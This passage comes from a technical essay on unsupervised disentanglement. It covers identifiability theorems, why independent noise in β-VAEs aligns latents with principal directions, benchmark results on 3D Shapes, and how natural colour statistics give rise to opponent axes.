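*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses a second observed variable, called an auxiliary variable. This can be the time of each measurement or, in video with sound, the soundtrack for the pictures or the pictures for the soundtrack. The factors must be independent once this variable is known, and their distributions must change with it. The proof also requires the variable to take more values than there are factors, so three colour factors would need at least four conditions, perhaps dawn, noon, dusk and lamplight.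 A list of colours alone has no such variable, and adding colour names would mean adding labels. Camera timestamps involve no human judgement about colour, but a network that uses them is learning from more than compression.

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues do without the second variable in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022). They assume that the latents follow a mixture of Gaussians, with an unknown number of clusters, and that the decoder is piecewise affine, or made of flat pieces joined together. Many ordinary networks have such decoders. In the weaker versions of the theorem, the data determine the latents up to an affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch and shear them. The twisted hue plane is not an affine transformation of the straight one, so these assumptions would exclude it. An affine transformation could turn a colour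 wheel into an ellipse, but it would keep the hues in order.

Stronger conditions on the clusters and the decoder also fix the individual axes, up to order, scale and shift. Colours from photographs of a few surfaces, such as sky, foliage and skin, might form suitable clusters. An evenly filled RGB cube has sharp edges and no clusters, so it fits the assumptions poorly. With only one cluster, the model is an ordinary VAE, and the 45° ambiguity remains. A piecewise affine decoder with enough pieces can also closely approximate a curved recoding, so on limited data the wrong code might fit almost as well as the right one.

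Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, instead restrict how the factors affect the data. They assume local isometry, which means that a small step in the factors changes the data by the same amount, whatever its direction or starting point. They also assume that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Their method uses PCA to fit a flat patch to the neighbourhood of each data point, then combines the patches into one map. Given enough data, the map matches the true factors up to a linear transformation, and ICA then finds the axes.

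Horan and colleagues tested their method on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images. An image generator produced each set while two of its internal controls varied evenly and independently. In one set, the controls changed a cat's fur colour and pose. The average correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.97 for their method and 0.39 for a deep autoencoder, although the autoencoder reconstructed the images very well. Training the standard autoencoders for longer improved the reconstructions but hardly changed the codes. Across the eight sets, these autoencoders did no better than PCA. The researchers caution that they didn't try all of the autoencoders' many settings, and that 3,000 images is a very dense sample for only two factors.

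Hue does not satisfy local isometry when saturation varies. Rotating the dull orange by 10° around the grey diagonal moves it about 0.07 in the RGB cube, while the same rotation moves pure red 0.14 and a grey not at all. The theorem allows each factor its own scale, but the scale for hue depends on saturation. Colour and size together also break the assumption, because recolouring a large ball in a picture changes more pixels than recolouring a small one. The red, green and blue values of a colour on its own satisfy the assumption exactly, because the factors are the data.

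### Factors that act at right angles

More recent work relaxes the isometry requirement. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, prove that independent factors are identifiable if the mapping from factors to data preserves angles, even if it changes lengths. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a wider family of conditions on how factors generate data. Because these conditions concern the generating process, the results hold for many distributions of the factors.

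Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, go further and drop independence. Their main local condition is that different factors act on the data at right angles. If a small increase in one factor changes the output numbers by a list **p**, and a small increase in another changes them by a list **q**, then

*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ = 0

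They also require that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare. Under a further technical condition on how these directions turn as the factors change, the factors are identifiable even when they are correlated, except for their order and a separate rescaling of each.

Simon and colleagues tested the idea by training 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that learn the distribution of their data, on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. All the flows fitted the data about equally well. Those trained without a penalty for breaking the right-angle condition consistently failed to recover the factors, while those trained with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly. This is further evidence that a good fit tells us little about a code, though it comes from data built to satisfy the theorem.

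The next table applies these requirements to an evenly filled RGB cube.

| Coordinates | Independent | Act at right angles | Every combination occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | yes | yes | yes |
| Light–dark and two opponent axes | no | yes | no |
| Lightness, hue angle, distance from grey | no | yes | no |
| HSV or HSL | yes | no | yes |

The opponent axes fail because the cube narrows towards its black and white corners, so a colour cannot be both almost white and strongly red. HSV allows any combination of its three values, but the directions in which they change RGB are not all perpendicular. At the dull orange, the directions for raising saturation and raising value are about 117° apart. Only red, green and blue meet every requirement, so the assumptions do give a unique answer for this set of colours, but that answer is the same three numbers the network received as input.

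This result would hold even if the channels were correlated, as long as every colour still occurred occasionally. At a correlation of 0.9, the theorem would still give red, green and blue as the factors, while linear compression picks out lightness. Both answers are mathematically sound because they rest on different definitions of a factor.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the choice of coordinates with a ball on a rectangular field. Distance and angle describe its position as fully as *x* and *y* do, and in both systems the two coordinates change in perpendicular directions. They prefer *x* and *y* because every combination of the two lies on the field. This preference depends on the shape of the field, just as a preference among colour coordinates depends on the shape of the set of possible colours.

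Suppose a training set contains colours of only one lightness, with a range of hues left out and distance from grey kept between two fixed limits. If the outer limit is small enough for every remaining hue to reach it inside the cube, these colours form a curved strip containing every combination of the remaining hues and distances from grey. On this strip, hue angle and distance from grey satisfy both main conditions, while straight opponent axes fail the one about combinations. If the greys are added back, hue angle fails at the centre, where changing it has no effect. Adding the missing hues instead closes the strip into a ring, so the angle must jump in value somewhere. The choice of training colours can therefore determine whether hue can be identified from the data at all.

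## Variational autoencoders and tests on images with known factors

Most reports of networks separating factors without labels concern variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's training loss adds a term to the reconstruction error. This term can change when the code is rotated, so it can partly determine which rotation the network learns, which reconstruction error alone does not. Researchers have tested VAEs mainly on computer-generated pictures because the program that draws each picture also records its factors.

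### The loss and the weight beta

The encoder of a VAE computes two numbers for each latent, a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ². The program then draws the latent's value *z*ⱼ at random from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the drawn values. The loss for one input is

(average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² over the draws) + (β/2) Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The sum is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of this input's code lies from a standard Gaussian. The divergence is zero only when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. A latent in that state is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. To carry information, a latent needs a mean that varies between inputs and a variance small enough that the noise doesn't hide the differences, and both raise the penalty. For example, a latent with a mean of 0 and a variance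 of 0.01 adds about 1.8β.

Higgins and colleagues introduced the weight β in 2017 and called the resulting model a β-VAE. The original VAE has β = 1. A value of β means little on its own because it depends on how the program scales the reconstruction error. Published values range from well above 1 to far below 1.

### Why independent noise favours some axes

The noise on each latent is independent of the noise on the others. Programmers adopted this arrangement mainly because it is easy to compute. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) showed in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that it also favours particular axes.

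Suppose the noise is small. Raising latent *j* slightly changes the decoder's outputs by that amount times a list of numbers **c**ⱼ, one for each output. These lists are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, the table of its rates of change. Because the noise on different latents is independent, its effects on the squared error simply add up, and on average they come to

σ₁²‖**c**₁‖² + σ₂²‖**c**₂‖² + … + σₖ²‖**c**ₖ‖²

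A larger variance on latent *j* therefore adds σⱼ²‖**c**ⱼ‖² to the error, but it also takes (β/2) log σⱼ² off the penalty. The penalty contains a bare σⱼ² as well, which hardly matters for a latent in use because its variance is far below 1. (Rolínek and colleagues checked a simplified penalty of this kind on five datasets, and it stayed within 3% of the true one for at least 90% of the training time.) The two effects balance at

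σⱼ² = β / (2‖**c**ⱼ‖²)

With this variance, the noise on each latent adds exactly β/2 to the error, whatever the decoder. The code still affects the logarithm in the penalty, which becomes

β (log‖**c**₁‖ + log‖**c**₂‖ + … + log‖**c**ₖ‖) + a constant

If we rotate the latents and the decoder undoes the rotation, the reconstruction from the means and the sum of the μⱼ² stay the same, but the column lengths change. With two latents, the columns are two sides of a parallelogram with area ‖**c**₁‖‖**c**₂‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between them. Rotating the latents does not change this area, so the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular (sin θ = 1). The sum of the logarithms of the lengths is the logarithm of that product, so it is smallest there too. With more latents, the same argument applies to volume.

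In the earlier colour example, with a correlation of 0.9 between channels, lightness has a variance of 2.8*v* and each chromatic direction has 0.1*v*. Suppose a model with a very small β has two latents with unit variance. If one latent holds lightness and the other holds a chromatic direction, the squared column lengths are 2.8*v* and 0.1*v*, and the product of the lengths is 0.53*v*. After a 45° rotation, both squared lengths are 1.45*v*, and the product of the lengths is also 1.45*v*. Mixing the factors therefore raises the loss by β × log(1.45/0.53), or about 1.0β, per colour. Both latents in the mixed code affect lightness, so both must be precise. In the separated code, the chromatic latent can have 28 times the noise variance of the lightness latent.

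A linear autoencoder could mix lightness with colour without increasing its reconstruction error. The VAE's noise resolves that ambiguity, but not the one inside the chromatic plane. The columns for the two chromatic latents are perpendicular and each has a squared length of 0.1*v*, so any rotation within the plane gives another perpendicular pair with the same lengths.

Rolínek and colleagues tested such a tie with points from a flat square tilted in three-dimensional space. When the sides were equal, a linear β-VAE found axes at a different angle in each run, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51 out of 1. Stretching one side by 20% raised the score to 0.76, and a 50% stretch raised it to 0.98. In the earlier colour example with slightly unequal correlations, the spread along one chromatic direction was about 3.2 times that along the other, so a linear VAE should find those two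 axes reliably if β is low enough.

The penalty also means that a linear VAE uses a latent for a principal direction only if the variance along it exceeds β/2. An unused latent's mean stays near 0, its variance stays near 1, and the decoder ignores it. In the equal-correlation example, the VAE drops both chromatic directions once β exceeds 0.2*v*, but keeps lightness until β reaches 5.6*v*. Stronger compression would therefore leave the network with a clean latent for lightness and none for colour.

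Rolínek and colleagues also trained β-VAEs whose noise could be correlated across latents, which restores the freedom to rotate the code. On a rectangle with one side twice as long as the other, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.71, the same as for a plain autoencoder. Independent noise was therefore responsible for the alignment.

In a nonlinear decoder, the columns differ from one colour to another, so the argument for right angles applies at each colour separately. The noise should therefore push a VAE away from HSV and HSL, whose columns are not all perpendicular. Perpendicularity alone does not distinguish straight opponent axes from their polar form, because the columns are perpendicular in both.

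### Ten hues on one latent

Most of the experiments use two image datasets, dSprites and 3D Shapes. Each dSprites image shows a white shape on a black background, and the factors are shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position, but not colour. Each 3D Shapes image shows one object in a simple room. Its factors are floor hue, wall hue and object hue, with ten values each, along with the object's shape and size and the scene's orientation. 3D Shapes contains every combination of these factors once, for a total of 480,000 images.

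The factors in these test images are independent of each other, which is rarely true of photographs. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) adds that real data probably involve far more factors than a network has latents, so any code for the data must be a simplification.

Hue is the only colour property among the six factors in 3D Shapes, so the images cannot show whether a network separates hue from saturation and lightness. A network that gives floor hue, wall hue and object hue a latent each has separated the colours of three regions, but it may have no general representation of hue that applies to all three.

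The ten values also make hue easier to encode. With ten evenly spaced hues, the jump that any single hue latent must make can fall in a 36° gap that contains no training pictures. A latent might rise in steps from red at 0° to a pinkish red at 324°, then drop back to its starting value between 324° and 360°. If the encoder were given a wall with a hue of 342°, the code would probably land near the middle of the scale, and the decoder might output a green wall.

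Noise tends to put the ten hues in order along the latent. When noise pushes a code into the range of the next hue, the reconstruction error is much smaller if that hue is a similar colour. For fully saturated colours, the squared RGB distance is 0.20 or 0.36 between neighbouring hues and between 2.0 and 3.0 for opposite hues. In *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, Michlo, Klein and James (2022) describe this mechanism for factors in general and conclude that VAEs arrange pictures by pixel distance, which happens to match the factors in the standard test sets.

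Researchers often score the result with the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, they measure how much information each latent gives about it. They subtract the second-highest amount from the highest and divide the difference by the information needed to specify the factor completely. The MIG is the average over all factors. It is 1 if, for each factor, one latent determines it fully and the others give no information about it.

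The MIG measures axis alignment but not organisation, so a latent with the ten hues in random order would score just as well. It also gives a low score to a code that keeps the hue circle intact. Suppose two noiseless latents hold the cosine and sine of the hue angle. Telling ten hues apart takes 3.32 bits. Because some hues share a cosine and others share a sine, the cosine latent gives 2.52 bits and the sine latent 2.32. Dividing the gap of 0.20 bits by 3.32 makes hue's contribution to the MIG only 0.06, although the two latents together represent the circle perfectly. A network with a high MIG for hue on 3D Shapes must therefore have laid the hues out along a line, separating some that are neighbours on the circle.

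### Why large coloured areas come first

β-VAEs had early success on pictures like these. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess and colleagues let the code carry more information as training went on. The network learned the position of the dSprites shape first, then its size, form and orientation. They suspected that each latent settled on a component with a different effect on the reconstruction error, and that independent noise was responsible. Rolínek and colleagues' derivation later supported both ideas.

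Michlo and colleagues could predict this order without training a network. They took pairs of pictures that differed in only one factor and averaged the squared difference between their pixels. In dSprites, position had the largest average, followed by size, shape and orientation. In 3D Shapes, the average was 0.112 for wall hue, 0.109 for floor hue, 0.042 for object hue and 0.021 for shape. Orientation had the smallest, at 0.012.

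By this measure, a VAE should learn the wall's hue well before the object's, although people would call both "hue". The walls cover more pixels, so getting their colour wrong adds more to the reconstruction error. Colour has no special status as a concept in this theory. A VAE with a tight bottleneck might leave out the colours of small objects altogether if the pictures have large textured backgrounds.

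The near tie between wall and floor hue also resembles the equal-sided square, in which the axes were free to rotate. The tie is unlikely to be exact at every point, because the decoder is nonlinear and the effect of a hue change varies by hue. But the near tie may partly explain why repeated runs on 3D Shapes give such different scores.

### Twelve thousand trained models

A few successful networks cannot show how reliable a method is. Locatello and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem, also ran the largest test of VAE methods. They compared the β-VAE with five variants, one that gradually loosened the bottleneck and four that penalised statistical dependence between latents in different ways. They trained each method on seven datasets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices. This produced 12,600 models, all with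 the same architecture and ten latents.

The random seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, so a method's average score is a poor predictor of how any single network trained with it will score. Locatello and colleagues also found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors. Reusing settings that had worked on another dataset did not solve the problem.

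Suppose 50 VAEs train on the same pictures and three develop a clean latent for wall hue. To find those three, the experimenter has to compare the latents with the known hues, or look at the decoded pictures and recognise hue in them. Either way, the experimenter is using the human category that the network was supposed to discover by itself. The method finds hue without labels only if most runs develop such a latent, or if a label-free measure can identify the runs that do.

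Locatello and colleagues also found that, in most methods, a stronger penalty made the noisy samples that the decoder receives less correlated across latents. But the means, which researchers usually treat as the code, generally became more correlated. The study also found no evidence that disentangled codes reduce the number of labelled examples a later task needs.

Three of the seven datasets were modified versions of dSprites. One gave each shape a random colour, and another used patches of Munch's *The Scream* in random colour shades as backgrounds. These colours were not among the scored factors, so a latent that tracked one of them earned no credit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of this work, reports that different scores do not always agree on what is disentangled.

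### Changing the pixels and keeping the factors

If VAEs detected the factors themselves, slight changes to the pixels that kept the factors the same should make little difference. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this on dSprites and 3D Shapes in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*.

They first trained several β-VAEs on the original pictures and kept two, one that separated the factors well and one that mixed them. They then trained another network to add a pattern to each picture that would make it easier to rebuild from the mixed code and harder to rebuild from the separated one. The pattern depended only on the picture's factor values, and a fixed limit kept it faint (for 3D Shapes, no pixel value changed by more than 0.175). The altered dataset had the same factors in the same combinations, and the factors remained independent.

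As a control, they added random pixel noise of the same maximum strength. They then trained new networks on each version, with ten seeds per setting and as many latents as factors. The table gives the average MIG on 3D Shapes.

| Method | Original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| TC-β-VAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
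| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

FactorVAE and TC-β-VAE penalise dependence between latents. SlowVAE also uses the order of pictures in time and assumes that few factors change from one moment to the next. All four VAE methods did much worse on the altered pictures, although random noise did not hurt their performance. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which uses time order but is not a VAE, was unaffected by the alterations. A plain autoencoder scored only 0.06 on the original pictures.

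The MIG averages over six factors, so the table doesn't give a separate score for hue, but its averages limit what that score could be. An average of 0.60 means that the six scores add up to 3.6. The three factors other than hue can contribute at most 3, so the three hues must have averaged at least 0.20. After the alteration, the six scores added up to 0.54, so the hues averaged at most 0.18, even if every other factor scored zero. The β-VAE's average score for hue must therefore have fallen at least slightly, and probably by much more.

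The result fits the noise-based explanation. An ordinary β-VAE aligns its latents with directions in which neighbouring pictures differ by different amounts. In the original 3D Shapes, those directions happen to match the factors. The added patterns turned the directions towards mixtures of factors, so the latents aligned with those mixtures instead. PCL's steady score suggests that the large-scale differences between pictures remained. Retuning the penalty helped little. Some scores recovered at much stronger settings, but at those settings the networks had begun to shut down latents, leaving too few to represent every factor.

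Zietlow and colleagues optimised the patterns to promote a particular mixed code, so we cannot infer from the results how often natural images would make a VAE mix factors in this way. The experiment does show that a VAE can fail to separate factors even when they are independent and all present in the images. SlowVAE's drop is especially informative, because its designers had proved that the factors are identifiable under its assumptions.

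Michlo and colleagues reached a similar result by removing the useful pixel distances. Their dataset shows a red, a green and a blue square, each moving on a grid with steps as wide as the square. A square's different positions therefore never overlap, and moving it one step changes the pixels exactly as much as moving it seven. A person would immediately see that the factors are horizontal and vertical position, but β-VAEs failed to separate them, as did a method that trains on pairs of pictures that share some factors.

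Michlo and colleagues then reduced the grid steps so that squares in neighbouring positions overlapped, and the scores improved. Adding a second error term that compared blurred versions of the pictures also improved the scores on the original grid, because blurred squares overlap even when the sharp ones don't. The factors stayed the same throughout, so success depended on how the error measure related one picture to another.

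Hue is easier than position in this respect, but only because the experimenter chose to code the pictures in RGB. If a file stored ten colours as ten codes that were all equally far apart, nothing in the error measure would lead a VAE to place orange between red and yellow.

Michlo and colleagues conclude that researchers have given too much credit to the penalty and too little to the match between data and error measure. Experiments with correlated noise suggest that both matter. Rolínek and colleagues' β-VAE scored 0.33 on dSprites with independent noise and 0.12 on the same images with correlated noise. A plain autoencoder scored 0.09. The data vary by different amounts in different directions, and independent noise aligns the latents with those directions.

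### An exact account of the noise

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, revised in April 2026, replaces the small-noise approximation with an exact equation. Let **Σ** be the covariance matrix of the noise for a given input. With β scaled as in the loss above, the best choice satisfies

**Σ**⁻¹ = **I** + (2/β) × (average of **J**ᵀ**J** − **R** over the noise)

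Here **J** is the decoder's Jacobian, and **J**ᵀ**J** is diagonal when the columns of **J** are perpendicular. The matrix **R** depends on the decoder's curvature and the remaining reconstruction error. Independent noise makes **Σ** diagonal, so the equation can hold only if the average on the right is diagonal too.

This doesn't force the columns to be perpendicular everywhere, because off-diagonal terms can cancel between **J**ᵀ**J** and **R**, or between different points in the region that the noise covers. Allen suggests that such cancellations may explain why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently. The equation may also explain why a larger β helps. A larger β widens the noise, so the regions for different inputs overlap more and a single decoder has to satisfy the condition in all of them.

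Allen defines disentanglement as the distribution of decoded outputs splitting into independent factors, one for each latent. This requires the columns to be perpendicular and the length of each column to depend only on its own latent. If the data come from a decoder that meets both conditions, a VAE that also meets them and matches the data's distribution will recover the same factors, up to order and sign. The proof excludes ties like the one in the equal-correlation example.

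The second condition distinguishes between the two descriptions of the chromatic plane, which the requirement of perpendicular columns could not do. One unit along a straight red–green axis always changes the RGB values by the same amount, while one unit of hue angle changes them more the farther the colour is from grey. By Allen's definition, opponent axes can be disentangled, but hue angle and distance from grey cannot be if both vary. Hue can qualify when saturation is fixed, as long as the data leave out part of the circle or contain only separate hues. 3D Shapes comes close to this case, so it is an unusually favourable test for hue.

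Allen trained VAEs on dSprites and averaged the results over five runs. With independent noise, the MIG generally increased with β, and so did a measure of how diagonal the matrices were. With correlated noise, neither showed a clear trend. The matrix **J**ᵀ**J** became closer to diagonal than the curvature term, as the theory predicts. Allen also trained VAEs while lowering β from 1 to 0.001. These disentangled the factors well and produced sharp images, whereas keeping β high throughout training tends to blur them. dSprites has no colour, so these experiments support the mechanism but do not test it on colour.

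Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, trained autoencoders with three latent channels on photographs. In the VAE, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled opponent colours, as Rolínek and colleagues' theory predicts. A plain autoencoder aligned with the same axes, although it adds no noise and its loss does not depend on how the latent channels are rotated. Some bias other than the noise must have aligned it, perhaps from the architecture or the optimiser acting on the colour statistics of photographs.

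## Colour statistics of photographs

Part of the alignment in Santamaria and colleagues' plain autoencoder may come from the photographs, because natural colours vary far more in some directions than in others. Well before anyone trained a deep autoencoder on photographs, vision scientists measured these differences to learn why the eye recodes its signals into opposites such as blue and yellow before sending them to the brain.

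### Efficient coding

The usual explanation is efficient coding, an idea that Simoncelli and Olshausen trace to Attneave (1954) and Barlow (1961). A visual system with limited capacity wastes some of it when two signals carry the same information, so it should remove that redundancy before passing the signals on. An autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck is under similar pressure to remove redundancy.

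Colour channels are highly redundant. *The Utility of Decorrelating Colour Spaces in Vector Quantised Variational Autoencoders* (Akbarinia, Gil-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) measured the correlations between channels in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table includes LMS, which represents colour by the responses of the eye's three types of cone (sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths), and DKL, an opponent space based on recordings from monkeys.

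| Colour space | Channels 1 and 2 | Channels 1 and 3 | Channels 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| LMS | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| CIELAB | −0.14 | 0.13 | −0.34 |
| DKL | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.61 |

At a correlation of 0.90, a linear prediction of green from red leaves only 19% of green's variance unexplained. Opponent spaces remove most of this overlap, but one pair of DKL channels still has a correlation of 0.61.

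The RGB correlations also determine which axes PCA should find. If the three channels have equal variance, a direction close to grey accounts for 90% of the total variance, a direction from orange to azure for 8%, and one from green to magenta for 2%. The standard deviation along the first chromatic direction is about 1.9 times that along the second. According to Rolínek and colleagues' results, this difference is enough for a linear VAE to find both axes reliably.

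### Cone signals in foliage scenes

In 1983 Buchsbaum and Gottschalk worked out how a visual system could remove the correlations between cone signals. They used model stimuli rather than photographs, and derived one channel much like luminance and two opponent channels, blue–yellow and red–green. Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao did a similar analysis on real scenes in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images* (1998). They recorded 12 views of woodland, rainforest and mangrove swamp near Baltimore and Brisbane with a hyperspectral camera, which took a separate picture in each of 43 narrow wavelength bands. They then calculated how strongly the three types of cone would respond in daylight from the spectrum at each of 196,608 pixels.

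They then took the logarithm of each response, subtracted its average over the image, and applied PCA. If L, M and S stand for these adjusted logarithms, the three axes are close to

light–dark = (L + M + S)/√3

yellow–blue = (L + M − 2S)/√6

red–green = (L − M)/√2

The whole numbers are approximations that differ from the fitted weights by less than 0.04. The standard deviations along the axes were 0.353, 0.0732 and 0.00745. Squaring them gives the shares of variance in the next table, which also includes a control that Ruderman and colleagues ran with random light.

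| Axis | Share of variance, foliage scenes | Share of variance, random spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Light–dark | 95.8% | 56.5% |
| Yellow–blue | 4.1% | 43.5% |
| Red–green | 0.04% | 0.02% |

Logarithms help to separate colour from shading. When a leaf tilts and catches twice as much light, L, M and S each rise by 0.30. Its light–dark coordinate rises by 0.52, but the two opponent coordinates stay the same because they depend only on the ratios between cone responses. Without logarithms, PCA still finds nearly the same axes, but the spread of colours along the yellow–blue axis grows in proportion to their brightness, so the coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent.

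A linear autoencoder with two latents, trained on these log signals, would keep the light–dark and yellow–blue axes. It would lose only 0.04% of the variance, but it could not distinguish reds from greens of the same lightness and yellowness. In a linear VAE, the red–green latent would shut down at a β almost 100 times smaller than the yellow–blue latent would. Variance is a poor guide to usefulness here. L and M responses differ by only a couple of per cent in these scenes, yet Ruderman and colleagues suggest that these differences may be critical to primates looking for food.

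### Opponent axes are not hue and saturation

The measured statistics predict one light–dark axis and two opponent axes, but not separate latents for hue, which is an angle in the opponent plane, and saturation, which is a distance in it.

The foliage colours hardly form a colour wheel. If they follow a Gaussian distribution with the measured spreads, two-thirds of them lie within 10° of the yellow–blue line through the average colour, compared with 11% for an even spread of angles. The average colour is also on the yellow side of grey, and its distance from grey is more than twice the standard deviation along the yellow–blue axis within an image. Most pixels in such scenes therefore fall on the yellow side of grey, and their hues cover only part of the circle. A network compressing these colours would gain little by building a complete wheel like the one in the experiments on evenly spaced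 hues.

### The influence of receptors, cameras and scenes

PCA readily produces opponent axes. When three signals all correlate positively with one another, the direction of greatest variance has weights of the same sign. Any direction perpendicular to it must mix positive and negative weights, so that the products of the two sets of weights sum to zero. PCA on pupils' marks in mathematics, physics and history would contrast some subjects with others for the same reason. Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski (2002), in *Color opponency is an efficient representation of spectral properties in natural scenes*, point out that PCA therefore leads inevitably to colour opponency. The presence of opponent axes in a compressed code is thus, on its own, weak evidence of anything specific to colour. Which signals oppose each other, and how much of the variance each opposition accounts for, are more informative.

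The cones themselves explain much of the answer to the first question. The axes barely moved in the control with random spectra, where every wavelength varied independently and any correlation between cones came from the overlap in their sensitivities. L and M cones respond to such similar wavelengths that their signals agree under almost any light, so the natural contrast is between S and the other two. But the shares of variance changed a great deal. With random spectra, the spread along the light–dark axis was only 1.14 times that along yellow–blue, compared with 4.8 times in the foliage scenes. Because the two spreads are nearly equal with random spectra, a VAE trained on those spectra might well mix lightness with colour, whereas one trained on natural spectra should separate them.

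Natural light is redundant even without overlapping cones. Lee and colleagues compared human cones with imaginary receptors whose sensitivities did not overlap at all, and calculated the correlation between the long- and medium-wavelength signals:

| Light | Human cones | Receptors without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Random spectra | 0.91 | 0 |

The spectra of natural scenes alone thus produce about as much correlation as the overlap between cones does.

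Koenderink and van Doorn (2017), in *Colors of the Sublunar*, derive the axes for camera images from this property of natural light. Natural spectra are fairly smooth, so neighbouring bands of wavelengths vary together more closely than distant ones. Suppose the correlation is 1 − ε between red and green and between green and blue, but 1 − 2ε between red and blue. For small ε, the principal directions in (R, G, B) are approximately

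(1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 2, −1)

and the variance along red minus blue is three times that along green minus the other two. Red minus blue measures the slope of the spectrum across the visible range, and the remaining axis measures its curvature. The ImageNet correlations fit this account quite well, with a ratio of 3.7 instead of 3.

Koenderink and van Doorn checked the prediction on about 5 billion RGB samples from five large photographs and 11 image collections. Most of the pictures were uncalibrated, and cameras and editing software alter the channels in unknown ways. In a simulation, they gave each channel its own random scaling and brightness curve, and the covariances before and after still had a median correlation of 0.991. Across the real collections, the axes clustered around the predicted directions.

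These directions differ slightly from those Ruderman and colleagues found for cones. A camera's green channel lies roughly midway between red and blue, whereas the M cone is far closer to L than to S. The main chromatic axis of camera images therefore runs from orange to azure, and the weaker one from green to magenta. An autoencoder trained on ordinary image files receives only the camera's channels, so its axes should follow the camera's statistics. If they do, they can fairly be called "opponent" but not "human-like".

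The choice of scenes mainly affects how much colour there is to encode. In Koenderink and van Doorn's collections, the light–dark axis had between 1.8 and 23 times as much variance as the other two combined, or 64% to 96% of the total. Landscapes also contain two populations of colours. In 410 photographs of open country, the top quarter had a bluish average of (0.50, 0.63, 0.73) and the bottom quarter a brownish one of (0.39, 0.40, 0.28). Ruderman and colleagues avoided sky and report that colour distributions differ considerably between images. They also warn that their axes depend crucially on giving the three logarithmic signals the same scale. Rescaling S to reflect the lower sensitivity of S cones, for example, would change the axes.

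### Edges of light and colour

The analysis so far treats each pixel separately, but an image autoencoder compresses neighbouring pixels together. Ruderman and colleagues also applied PCA to patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which have 27 numbers each. The principal patterns could have mixed colours and positions in any way, but each lay almost entirely along a single colour axis: light-dark, yellow-blue, or red-green.

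ICA is a better test because its independent components do not have to be perpendicular, so it can find a code without opponency. Lee and colleagues applied it to patches of 7 by 7 pixels from eight hyperspectral images of outdoor scenes around Bristol. Each patch had 147 log cone signals, and ICA learned 147 patterns whose weighted sum can rebuild any patch. Some patterns were a single uniform colour. Others were edges between light and dark grey, or between opposing colours such as light blue and dark yellow. Lee and colleagues describe their results as qualitatively similar to those Hoyer and Hyvärinen obtained in 2000 by applying ICA to ordinary RGB photographs.

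Opponency also appeared with the imaginary non-overlapping receptors, so neither PCA's perpendicular axes nor the overlap between human cones is needed to produce it. Many of the ICA patterns ran from blue to orange or from bluish green to orange, at an angle to the axes that PCA finds. The ICA code was also more compact, using 1.83 bits per pixel at the same precision, compared with 4.46 for PCA and 7.50 for the raw signals.

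ICA separates grey edges from coloured ones, but it does not give an object's hue its own latent. Each coloured pattern has a position and usually an orientation as well as a colour, so if an orange ball moves a few pixels to the left, a different set of patterns responds even though the ball's hue is the same. A program would have to combine many latents to identify the ball as orange.

### Sparse codes and unique hues

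In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) asked what the distribution of natural colours contains beyond the variances and correlations that PCA uses. They simulated cone responses for 503 calibrated images from five collections, totalling more than 225 million pixels. PCA gave almost exactly the axes that Ruderman and colleagues had found. They then rescaled the three axes to equal variance, which removes everything PCA could use and leaves only the shape of the distribution.

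That shape is far from Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are, is zero for a Gaussian. It was −0.6 along the light–dark axis, 4.3 along the yellow–blue axis and 27.0 along the red–green axis. Most pixels are close to grey, but strongly coloured ones are much more common than in a Gaussian with the same variance, and they cluster in a few directions. Belsten and colleagues suspect that objects with one strong colour throughout, such as fruit, foliage and sky, cause this, but they have not tested it. Ruderman and colleagues' distributions looked closer to Gaussian, perhaps because their dataset had about a thousandth as many pixels and only foliage scenes.

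Belsten and colleagues compressed the rescaled colours **x** with sparse coding, which penalises the total activity of the latents. For each colour, their program chooses latents *s*ᵢ ≥ 0 that minimise

½‖**x** − Σᵢ *s*ᵢ**a**ᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ *s*ᵢ

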